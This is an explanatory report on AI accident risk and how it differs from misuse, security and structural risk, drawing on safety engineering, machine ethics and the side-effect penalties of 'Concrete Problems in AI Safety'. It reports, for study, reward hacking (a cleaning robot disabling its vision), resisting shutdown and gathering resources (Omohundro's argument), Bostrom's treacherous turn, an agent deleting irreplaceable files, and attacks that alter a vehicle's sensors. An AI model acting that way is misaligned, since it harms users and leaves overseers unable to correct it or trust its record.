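# Accident Risk from AI Systems and How It Differs from Misuse, Security and Structural Risk

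## What counts as an AI accident

An AI accident is harm from an artificial intelligence system that behaves in a way its designers did not intend. The typical case in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is a self-driving car that crashes because its software misunderstands its surroundings. Harm can also come from people who use AI systems to hurt others or who attack the systems themselves, and commercial or military competition can cause harm without malice on anyone's part. These kinds of harm call for different remedies and often different specialists, so researchers have argued for about a decade over where accidents end and the other kinds begin.

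### Learning systems, objectives and agents

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour instead of following rules written by a programmer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes machine learning as the subfield of AI in which computers learn patterns and form associations from data. This learning happens in training, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the repeated adjustment of a model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part of the model influences another. The rule that a finished system uses to tell a cyclist from a lamp post, for example, is contained in a very large number of weights rather than written down by anyone, and the system's developers find out how good the rule is mainly by testing.

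The objective function is the formal score that training pushes up. Designers rarely manage to put everything they care about into it. For instance, a delivery vehicle might gain a point for each parcel that arrives on time and lose many for each collision. If the score doesn't include how much room to leave when overtaking, the vehicle may learn to pass cyclists as closely as saves time. More training only makes the system better at the wrong task. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, point out that a wrong objective function leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

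An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction, such as a program that creates files and hands work to other programs, or a vehicle that plans and drives a route. Amodei and colleagues expected accidents to matter more as AI systems became more autonomous. A person can refuse a system's recommendation, but a system in direct control can do damage that people may be unable to correct.

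How much damage an AI failure does depends on where the system is used. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill, injure or cause other serious damage. *Safety Critical*, from the electrical engineers' professional body IEEE, includes major environmental harm. Image-recognition software that is harmless when sorting holiday photographs becomes safety-critical when it steers a van. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli observes that the fields where AI could do most good, such as transport and health care, are safety-critical.

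### Harm, hazard and risk

Engineers distinguish between harm, risk and safety. The usual definitions come from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide that two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product still carries some risk. What counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

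ISO/IEC defines a hazard as any potential source of harm. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, a manual for analysing complex systems, use a narrower definition that suits AI better: a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. They want engineers to distinguish hazards from both causes and losses. For example, "the vehicle does not keep a safe distance from obstacles" is a hazard, brake failure is one possible cause, and an injured cyclist is one possible loss. The designer can control the distance but has little control over whether a cyclist is there. Their term "loss" is also wider than "harm" in the standards, since it covers anything the people concerned find unacceptable, including a leak of sensitive information. The wider term is more useful here because AI agents that work only on computers can do serious damage of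 that kind without physically harming anyone.

ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In an invented example, a delivery van overtakes 200 cyclists a day, comes too close to one in 10,000 of them, and one close pass in 50 ends in a collision. The expected number of collisions per van per day is 200 × 1/10,000 × 1/50 = 0.0004, or about one every seven years. A fleet of 1,000 such vans would average one every two and a half days. The risk also depends on how severe the collisions are, since injuries could range from bruises to death.

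In the standards, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use that the supplier did not intend but that results from predictable human behaviour, such as a child climbing on a machine. The term does not imply malice. In debates about AI, however, and in the rest of this report, "misuse" means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm.

### One injured cyclist, six explanations

A self-driving delivery van injures a cyclist. The injury stays the same in everything that follows, and only the story behind it changes.

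Suppose the maker trained the van's software in a city with few cargo bikes. On a winter afternoon, a cyclist with a large box on the front of the bike comes out of a side street in low sun. The software mistakes the bike and box for a parked trailer, predicts that it will stay still, and steers the van across its path. The resulting crash is an accident. The difference between the training streets and the street where it happened is an example of distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it meets in use. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) examined more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, and found that AI failure (errors, malfunctions and biased output) was the most prominent route to harm. The archive depends on press reports, so it is a weak guide to how common each route is.

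Suppose someone has altered what the van's sensors see, perhaps with a pattern on the road that makes the software register an empty lane. The software errs again, but this time someone caused the error on purpose. AI security aims to protect systems against such people. Hoffmann cites experiments in which flaws in Tesla's Autopilot allowed an attacker to make the car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Most of the attacks on AI systems that she found in the archive, though, were experiments like these and hurt nobody.

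An authorized operator might also aim the van at the cyclist on purpose. Nobody has broken in, and the van goes where its operator sends it, so this is misuse. Hoffmann distinguishes misuse from what she calls harm by design, where the developer shares the harmful intention, as with apps built to make fake nude pictures of real people.

In another version, the software sees everything correctly. A child runs into the road, too close for the van to stop, and the cyclist is to the left. The van swerves left because its makers decided in advance that it should. Whether they decided well is a question for machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral judgements, and better cameras won't answer it. Someone who works on accidents would more likely ask why the van was going too fast to stop.

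Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition around AI, or from AI's effect on them, more than from one actor's malice or mistake. Competition put pressure on the developer in the months before the cargo bike crash in low sun. The developer had planned a winter of testing, but its managers cut the tests after a rival announced an early launch.

The effect can also run the other way, from the technology to society. Vans that work exactly as designed could make delivery so cheap that thousands of them fill the streets. Each stops only where the law allows, but together they occupy the kerb all day, so cyclists have to ride among faster traffic. A cyclist might pull out around a stationary van and be hit by another, even though it brakes as hard as its tyres permit. Hoffmann also found real harm from working systems, which she calls integration harm. In one of her examples, an audit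 found that Amazon's search engine ranked products that misinform about vaccines above accurate ones, although it was doing its ordinary job of promoting what is popular and relevant. Her category overlaps with structural risk but also covers a single system in the wrong place.

### Two questions that sort most cases

Did anyone involved want the harm? And did the system behave as its designers intended? Between them these questions place most cases.

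| What lay behind the injury | Did anyone want the harm? | Did the van behave as its designers intended? | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misread the cargo bike | No | No | Accident |
| An attacker altered what the sensors saw | Yes | No | AI security |
| The operator aimed the van at the cyclist | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| The van swerved to spare a child | No | Yes | Machine ethics |
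| The maker cut its tests, and the software misread the bike | No | No | Accident and structural risk |
| Thousands of vans crowded cyclists off the kerb | No | Yes | Structural risk |

Whether anyone wanted the harm matters in practice because an attacker, unlike low sun, looks for a weak spot and tries another once the maker has fixed the first. "Anyone" here means people. An AI system that pursues ends, or uses means, that its developers did not want is usually called misaligned, and any harm that results is an accident as long as no person wanted it.

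"Intended" refers to what the designers had in mind, which may differ from what they wrote down. The van that squeezes past cyclists because its score left out overtaking distance follows its objective function exactly, but a collision would still be an accident. An accident also doesn't require a part to break first. Leveson and Thomas describe a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals survived in the real aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight dip of the nose as a plane comes to a halt. Without that cue, pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to, and the remedy was to improve the software.

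Neither question always has a clear answer. Hoffmann treats intention as a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm somewhere in the middle, and classifies doubtful cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. Under that rule, we would presume that the managers who cut the winter tests did not want anyone hurt, even if an engineer had warned them in writing about cargo bikes. The rule seems right for sorting causes, but it would be a poor way to assign blame, and a court might well judge the managers differently.

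The questions also don't distinguish the swerve from the crowded streets. In both cases, nobody wanted the harm and the van did what its makers intended. But the swerve results from one moral choice built into one vehicle, while the crowding results from thousands of stops that are harmless on their own.

### When one event belongs to two categories

The crash after the shortened tests is both an accident, because the software misread the bike, and a case of structural risk, because competition led the maker to cut the tests that might have caught the fault. More winter data for this maker's software would address the first cause. A rule requiring every maker to test through a winter would address the second, since no maker would then fall behind its competitors by testing.

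Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe a case from early 2018, when a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but that engineers had switched the brake off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

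The case is hard to classify by asking what the designers intended. The engineers wanted the brake off, so in that respect the car did as they intended. But they built it to drive through a city without hitting people, and it failed to do that. This failure fits Amodei and colleagues' broad description of an accident, in which a designer has a task in mind and the system produces harmful and unexpected results. The question therefore has to be about the behaviour of the whole system rather than each of its settings. Even so, calling the crash an accident leaves out why the brake was off, which a regulator would most want to know.

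### The narrow and the broad sense of "AI safety"

The phrase "technical AI safety" has two meanings, and writers do not always say which they mean. The narrow meaning is the prevention of accidents. Amodei and colleagues used it that way in 2016, noting that public discussion often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety". Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) use similar terms in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, reserving "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for intentional attacks. They add that one can lead to the other, as when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and it crashes.

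In the broad sense, "AI safety" covers all work against harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Stanford HAI's *What is AI Safety?* likewise includes fraud and cyberattacks. The broad sense is also well established among technical researchers. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) present *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* as a consensus on technical AI safety research, and its summary for policymakers begins with cyber misuse, then covers biological and chemical weapons.

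In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad sense of AI safety, in which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that how a field is defined determines who reads whose work and whom politicians consult, and that narrower definitions have marginalised research on bias and privacy for no good reason. They cite the 2016 definition of accidents as an early statement of a view like their own, but this overstates the similarity, since that definition covers only unintended behaviour.

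Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from engineers' concern with health, property and the environment. They find that "safety" in AI has spread outwards, to social injustice and threats to human survival, and downwards, to milder harms such as those to mental wellbeing. They see both benefits and drawbacks in this widening and don't take a side.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini have a fair point about who gets heard, but asking whether accidents deserve separate treatment from misuse or attack requires a term for accident prevention alone. The broad sense of "technical AI safety" covers more than that, so this report uses the narrow sense unless a source plainly means the broad one.

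## Safety engineering, machine ethics and early warnings before 2016

Technical AI safety, in the narrow sense, grew out of older work. Safety engineers had long studied how machines hurt people by accident. Philosophers and computer scientists had tried to give machines moral judgement, and a few researchers had warned about machines that effectively pursue the wrong goal.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. It had an electron mode, in which magnets spread the beam to a safe concentration, and an X-ray mode, which needed a beam current about 100 times greater because a filter absorbed so much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode, so the basic hazard was a strong beam with the turntable in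 the wrong position.

*Medical Devices*, an appendix to Leveson's textbook *Safeware* (1995), describes a radiation therapy accident in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, went back to correct it, and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. She started the treatment, and the machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. The display showed that the patient had received far too little radiation, so she pressed the key to proceed. The reading was low because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, and later simulations put the actual dose at between 16,500 and 25,000. The patient died five months later.

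The software did contain coding errors, and most early accounts discussed only those. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) noted that an earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same error but injured nobody, because it had hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the machine from operating in a dangerous state. The manufacturer had replaced many of these with software checks in the Therac-25, where the error was lethal. Nobody could therefore have judged the software safe or unsafe without knowing what it controlled.

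The manufacturer's 1983 safety analysis excluded software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion and gave no justification for the figure. Experience seemed to support this confidence, since the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone.

### When every part works

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, concludes from cases like this that reliability and safety are different properties. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. The Therac-25 is an imperfect example because one of its parts was faulty, but Leveson (2012) gives a clearer one in *Engineering a Safer World*. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious electrical signals. Engineers expected this noise, and it did not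 count as a fault in the legs. But the software's requirements treated such signals as a sign of touchdown, so the software shut off the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Better legs or more careful programming would not have prevented the crash, because the problem was in how the two parts interacted, which someone had to notice.

Leveson extends the point to organisations, using the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, killing 193 people. In her account, the crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, and the officer who normally stayed to check had left early to keep to the schedule. The captain could not see the doors and had no indicator light. The open car deck, convenient for loading, let the water run to one side. The people who designed, scheduled and operated the ship each made decisions that looked reasonable from their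 own position. Leveson therefore calls safety a property of the whole system, including the people and the timetable.

Thirty years after the overdoses, Leveson (2017) wrote in *The Therac-25* that nearly all accidents involving software had come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. She gives no count, so this is an expert's judgement. If she is right, a wrong objective function is a new form of the old problem of software that correctly implements the wrong requirements.

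### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* summarises the theory. Some systems are both complex, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spreads before anyone can intervene. In such systems, small failures will sooner or later combine and defeat the safeguards. Three Mile Island had four failures, any one of which the operators could easily have handled alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

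Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent. He did not count Chernobyl or Bhopal as normal accidents, because people there had made large and avoidable mistakes. He thought that some systems that could cause catastrophes should be abandoned, scaled back or redesigned. Better management would not be enough, in his view, because tight coupling requires fast decisions from the top, while complexity requires decisions by the people closest to the problem.

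Researchers on "high-reliability organisations" replied that some organisations manage both. For *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts spent time aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launched and landed jets on a crowded, moving deck. Almost the whole crew changed about every forty months, yet the ships kept performing well. They credit this to constant retraining and a surprisingly flat way of working, among other things. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to halt operations if they saw a danger, without asking a superior, and faced no penalty for a false alarm.

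Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticize both Perrow and the high-reliability researchers. Perrow's scheme places nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, but no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining ranks as much safer but has a terrible record. They also object that Perrow treats safety measures mainly as added backups, which do make a system more complicated. Engineers can often remove the hazard instead, for example by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one. Air traffic control, one of the high-reliability researchers' main examples, is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far apart.

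Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, make a further criticism that matters more for AI, which is that the organisations in these studies had, by the researchers' own description, nearly full technical knowledge of their operations. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of a large neural network, and an operator may not know what a dangerous state of a learned system looks like in the way a sailor knows what a loose cable on a flight deck looks like. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, expect more normal accidents as AI components take on broader roles and make systems harder to understand. They also cite a limit on Perrow's argument, which is that an accident that is inevitable in the long run may not happen within the system's service life.

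### Why the usual methods fit learned behaviour badly

Safety standards for ordinary software assume that people know what the software should do and can check whether it does. Under ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of car electronics, engineers list the hazards, set safety goals, turn the goals into software requirements, and write code. They check each step against the one before and can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it guards against.

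Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reviewed the standard's software requirements and found two obstacles. The first is that nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, which is a large part of why developers use learning for the task. A training set cannot replace the specification because it does not cover every possible case, and dangerous cases are often rare in it. The second obstacle is that inspectors cannot read a network's weights the way they read code.

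They then estimated how many of the standard's checking methods would remain usable, giving a "highly recommended" method twice the weight of a "recommended" one. Without a specification, about half the verification methods and half the testing methods remained usable. With a specification but an unreadable model, 97 per cent of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26 per cent of the verification methods did.

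Developers therefore have to rely mostly on testing, which is a slow way to learn about rare events. Suppose the maker of the delivery van wants to be 95 per cent confident that the van passes too close to a cyclist less than once in 10,000 overtakes. The van must complete about 30,000 overtakes in a row without a close pass, since (1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 is roughly 0.05. This figure holds only if the test streets resemble the streets where the van will work, and the count may have to start again after a substantial change to the software.

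Aviation has a stricter version of the same problem, because its software standard requires developers to justify every line of code by a requirement. A trained network is one long mathematical expression, and *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that nobody can trace its weights back to requirements in that way. For cars, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had suggested setting separate safety requirements for functions that people can specify and functions that they cannot.

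According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), developers have since fitted a few learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, into the conventional process up to level C. The scale runs from E to A, and A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. But *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still puts the "specification bottleneck" first among the open challenges for learned systems that control physical equipment. It proposes that large AI models draft candidate requirements, which formal checks and human reviewers would then test.

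Leveson's approach transfers better than these line-by-line methods because it doesn't depend on understanding every part. An engineer could fit the van with a simple limiter that keeps it slow enough to stop within the distance the radar shows to be clear. The limiter works regardless of how the network recognises bicycles. The approach helps much less where no simple instrument can detect the hazard, as when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice. Critics of AI research returned to this systems view in objections that began in 2020.

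### Machine ethics and Yampolskiy's objection

Machine ethics focuses on the machine's own decisions. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted machines that follow explicit ethical principles and can cite them as reasons for their decisions. *Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent* (2007) describes their program for one medical dilemma, whether a health worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade the patient. The Andersons gave the program example cases with scores for the patient's autonomy, the harm avoided and the good done, along with ethicists' verdicts. From these it derived a general rule that the health worker should challenge the patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or forgo a great benefit.

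In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen described a range of machines, from those whose designers have settled every moral choice in advance to full moral agents, which they thought were still far off. They focused mostly on the middle of this range, on machines that can identify the morally relevant features of a situation and respond to them. A designer could work from the top down, by programming in a moral theory, or from the bottom up, by letting the machine learn from experience much as a child does. Wallach and Allen expected that a workable system would need both approaches.

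Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected machine ethics in a 2013 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach*. Yampolskiy argued that there is no accepted ethical standard for a machine to meet, because people disagree about ethics, and that people who know right from wrong often do wrong anyway. Yampolskiy wanted machines to be safe and obey the law rather than debate morality, and wanted engineers to look for proofs that a system will stay safe even as it improves itself. Dangerous systems, in this approach, would be confined so that they could affect the outside world only through narrow channels.

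Good moral judgement does not protect against false readings. Even with perfect moral judgement, the delivery van would still hit the cargo bike, because it would have misclassified the bike as a parked trailer. An attacker could also still fool the van by altering what its sensors register. The operator in Tyler meant well, but she pressed the key to proceed because the display wrongly showed an underdose.

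Perfect judgement would solve other problems. The van would no longer squeeze past cyclists to save time, whatever its objective function left out, and it would refuse an operator who tried to aim it at someone. But its makers would still have to test and verify that its judgement was that good, so Yampolskiy is right at least that moral machines would need safety engineers.

Safety engineering still involves ethical judgments, because someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dulac and colleagues point out that engineers can inform that decision but cannot settle it by engineering alone. Safety requirements can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of a train whose doors must stay shut unless it is at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. The designers can decide in advance which requirement takes priority, so the door controller never needs to reason about morality.

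This works less well as a machine's job becomes more open-ended. A home-care robot whose patient refuses medicine might try again, call a doctor or leave the patient alone. All of these may be legal, and which is safest depends on how much weight the patient's wishes deserve against their health. Designers cannot foresee every case, so the robot will need some moral content, whether or not anyone calls it a moral agent. Yampolskiy's argument is strongest for machines with narrow jobs, though the paper was mainly about much more powerful ones.

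### Warnings about powerful goals

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. A draughts program had already learned to beat the man who wrote it. Wiener pointed to the speed of such machines and argued that if people cannot intervene quickly enough to correct a machine, they need to be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. He imagined a machine that learns to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country needs, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the country's survival.

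In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni studied the problem in office software. Their example was a software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. They let users state two kinds of constraint: conditions that the agent must never disturb, and conditions that it may change temporarily but must restore before it finishes. They did not try to define harm in general. They built both kinds of constraint into an existing planning algorithm, which then rejected or repaired plans that violated them. The method protects only what users specify, so the agent may still delete files that no constraint covers.

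Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), argued that a sufficiently capable system would cause trouble even with a harmless goal. A robot whose only aim is to win at chess, for example, cannot win while it is switched off and could win more often with more computing power. Without special precautions, it would therefore resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, even if it had no fear of death or dislike of people. The argument assumes a system that plans coherently towards one goal and understands its own situation, which no machine of 2008 came close to doing.

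Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) distinguishes technical failure from philosophical failure. In a technical failure, the system does not work as its builders think it does. Yudkowsky tells a story, perhaps untrue, about an army that trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. In a philosophical failure, the builders try to make the wrong thing, and success would help nobody. Someone who sincerely believes that a certain political system will make everyone happy, and builds an AI to impose it, could fail in this way even if the software had no bugs.

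Technical failures are close to what this report calls accidents. Philosophical failures fall outside the category, because the system behaves as its designers intended. Yudkowsky admitted that the border between the two is thin. Suppose developers train a system to make people smile, and it fills the world with tiny pictures of smiling faces. The immediate failure is technical, because the developers never intended the pictures. But they also confused smiling with happiness, a philosophical mistake that would become clear if the system forced real people to smile instead.

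Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought many of these arguments to a much wider public. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable machine would not become benevolent simply by becoming more intelligent. He also described a "treacherous turn", in which a system with bad goals behaves well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it, and stops once they no longer can. If a system could do this, a long record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. The Therac-25's record also misled its makers, but the treacherous turn is a worse problem because the system would be misleading people deliberately.

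Bostrom considered two broad kinds of remedy: limiting what a machine can do, for example by confining it, and shaping its goals. He doubted that confinement would hold a superintelligent system for long. Shaping a machine's goals raises again the question that Yampolskiy had hoped to avoid, since someone has to choose the values or find a way for the machine to learn them.

### The 2015 letter and its research priorities

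In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed it, including many leading AI researchers. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, a longer document by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, accompanied the letter and sorted the technical work into four areas. The examples in this table apply them to the delivery van.

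| Area | Question for researchers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the system meet its formal requirements? | Prove that the speed limiter always overrides the route planner |
| Validity | Could it meet those requirements and still do harm? | Find out that the score for deliveries ignores overtaking distance |
| Security | Can outsiders manipulate it? | Stop an attacker from altering what the sensors register |
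| Control | Can people correct it once it is running? | Make sure that an operator can always stop the van |

The four areas bring together the older lines of work. Verification comes from software engineering, and validity covers the flawed requirements that Leveson blames for most software accidents. Control includes Omohundro's argument that a system pursuing a task has reason to avoid anything that would stop it. Security is a separate area because it deals with people who intend to interfere.

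The document discussed machine ethics outside its technical part, alongside questions of law and policy. Its example was a self-driving vehicle that must weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain and expensive damage to property. Ethics also came up in the technical discussion of validity, because researchers must first decide what good behaviour means in each field where a system will work. Amodei and colleagues gave less attention to that decision in 2016, when they grouped several problems of validity and control under the heading of accidents.

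## Accident prevention becomes a machine-learning research programme, 2016 to 2018

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues, six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wanted to turn worries about AI accidents into problems that machine-learning researchers could run experiments on. Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, and called most earlier discussion of AI safety risks "very hypothetical and speculative".

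Many AI researchers at the time disliked talk of distant dangers. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls that speakers at that summer's White House symposia on AI often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Amodei and colleagues argued that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking a superintelligent machine with the wrong objective, and that such scenarios tend to make the discussion imprecise. They didn't deny that such a machine would be dangerous. They also expected the same basic problems to matter more as systems became more capable, so that work on modest machines would carry over to powerful ones. Because they relied on this expectation, the paper gives some older concerns little space. Omohundro's worry that a machine might resist being switched off, for example, gets only a passing mention.

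### Two definitions of an accident

The paper defines "accident" twice. The abstract describes accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". Later, an accident is a situation in which a designer had a task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. This later definition depends on the gap between what the designer had in mind and what the system did, rather than on the quality of the design.

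A system can depart from what its designer had in mind without being poorly designed. Suppose the maker of the delivery van tests it for two full winters, with plenty of cargo bikes, and the van still hits a cyclist carrying a large mirror. The van clearly didn't do what the maker had in mind, but it is much harder to say whether the design was poor. If "poor" just means that a crash happened, the word adds nothing. If it means that the maker fell below some standard of care, nobody can call the crash an accident until an inquiry has decided who was to blame.

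The definitions also differ in which causes they cover. The paper's introduction defines poor design as a wrong objective function, carelessness about the learning process, or some other error in implementing machine learning. The engineers who switched off the Uber car's emergency brake made none of these errors. The crash fits the gap definition, as would most of the accidents that Leveson studied, but it hardly fits the introduction's definition. The gap definition is therefore better for classifying cases, and it matches how this report uses the term "accident". The narrower definition fits the research the paper proposed, which left out operators, managers and schedules. Raji and Dobbe later re-examined that omission.

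### Three places where a design goes wrong

Amodei and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | What the cleaning robot might do |
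|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| The objective is right but too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| The objective is right but the learning is faulty | Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket |
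| The objective is right but the learning is faulty | Distributional shift | Clean a factory floor by methods that are safe only in an office |

A designer can usually tell which row a problem belongs in by imagining an improvement and asking whether the problem would remain. The objective is wrong if the problem would remain even if the system learned perfectly, while a problem that would disappear once people could check every decision is one of insufficient oversight.

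Some cases fit two rows. A robot rewarded for a floor without visible dirt may push the dirt under a rug, which is reward hacking. But the designers probably chose that reward because inspecting every room thoroughly would take too long, so the case is also a problem of limited oversight. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and note that substitutes that are easier to check than the true objective make both side effects and reward hacking worse.

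### What a vase should cost

To prevent side effects, Amodei and colleagues suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. Listing everything the robot must not break would be simpler, but an office contains too many things for that.

A robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point for each step. The short path takes 4 steps and breaks a vase, while a detour around the vase takes 6. Without a penalty for breaking the vase, the short path earns 10 − 4 = 6 points and the detour 10 − 6 = 4, so the robot breaks the vase.

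Now the designer subtracts L points for each object that ends up changed from its starting state. The box counts too, because the penalty applies even to changes that are part of the task. The short path changes two objects and returns 6 − 2L, the detour changes one and returns 4 − L, and doing nothing returns 0.

The detour scores higher than the short path if 4 − L > 6 − 2L, so when L > 2, and higher than doing nothing if L < 4. Between these values, the robot takes the detour and protects the vase without any instruction about vases. It breaks the vase at L = 1, takes the detour at L = 3, and stands still at L = 5.

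But a slightly longer detour would eliminate this range. If the detour took 7 steps instead of 6, it would return 3 − L, and L would have to be both more than 3 and less than 3, so no penalty would make the robot prefer the detour. Exempting the box from the penalty would solve this, but the designer would then have to specify for every new task which changes are part of the job, which a general penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

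### Why the robot puts the cup back

Measuring change from the starting state has a worse flaw. Suppose a colleague takes a cup from the shelf and leaves it on a desk while the robot is working. The cup is no longer in its starting state, so the robot incurs the penalty L, although it never touched the cup. Returning the cup to the shelf would take the robot 2 extra steps.

The robot now earns 4 − 2L if it takes the detour and leaves the cup alone, and 2 − L if it takes the detour and returns the cup. Returning the cup is better whenever L is more than 2, so every penalty that protects the vase also rewards the robot for undoing what the colleague did.

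Amodei and colleagues had warned that an agent penalised for any change from the starting state would resist changes from any source, including other people. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed this in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it disturbs the dish. Under this penalty, the agent takes the sushi off the belt because eating it would be an irreversible change.

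Another approach compares the world with how it would be if the robot had done nothing. The colleague would have moved the cup anyway, so moving it no longer counts as the robot's effect. But "doing nothing" is not always harmless or even well defined, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out with the case of a robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues found another flaw when they rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an unbroken vase counted as a lasting change, and the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

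Their remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, so that the agent is penalized for a change only once. They also projected the results of acting and of doing nothing forward in time, to catch damage that comes later.

A penalty for side effects also needs to reflect the size of the change. If it depends only on whether the agent can restore the earlier state, it is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead measured how much harder the agent's action made it to reach each possible state of the world, and averaged the results. Three vases that can each be whole or broken give eight possible states. Breaking one vase puts four of the eight out of reach, a penalty of 1/2. Breaking all three puts seven out of reach, a penalty of 7/8. The penalty therefore rises with the damage, although the third vase adds only 1/8.

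This measure, combined with the step-by-step comparison, avoided all three kinds of bad behaviour in the researchers' small test worlds. They presented it as a bare minimum for a safe and useful agent and did not claim to have solved the problem.

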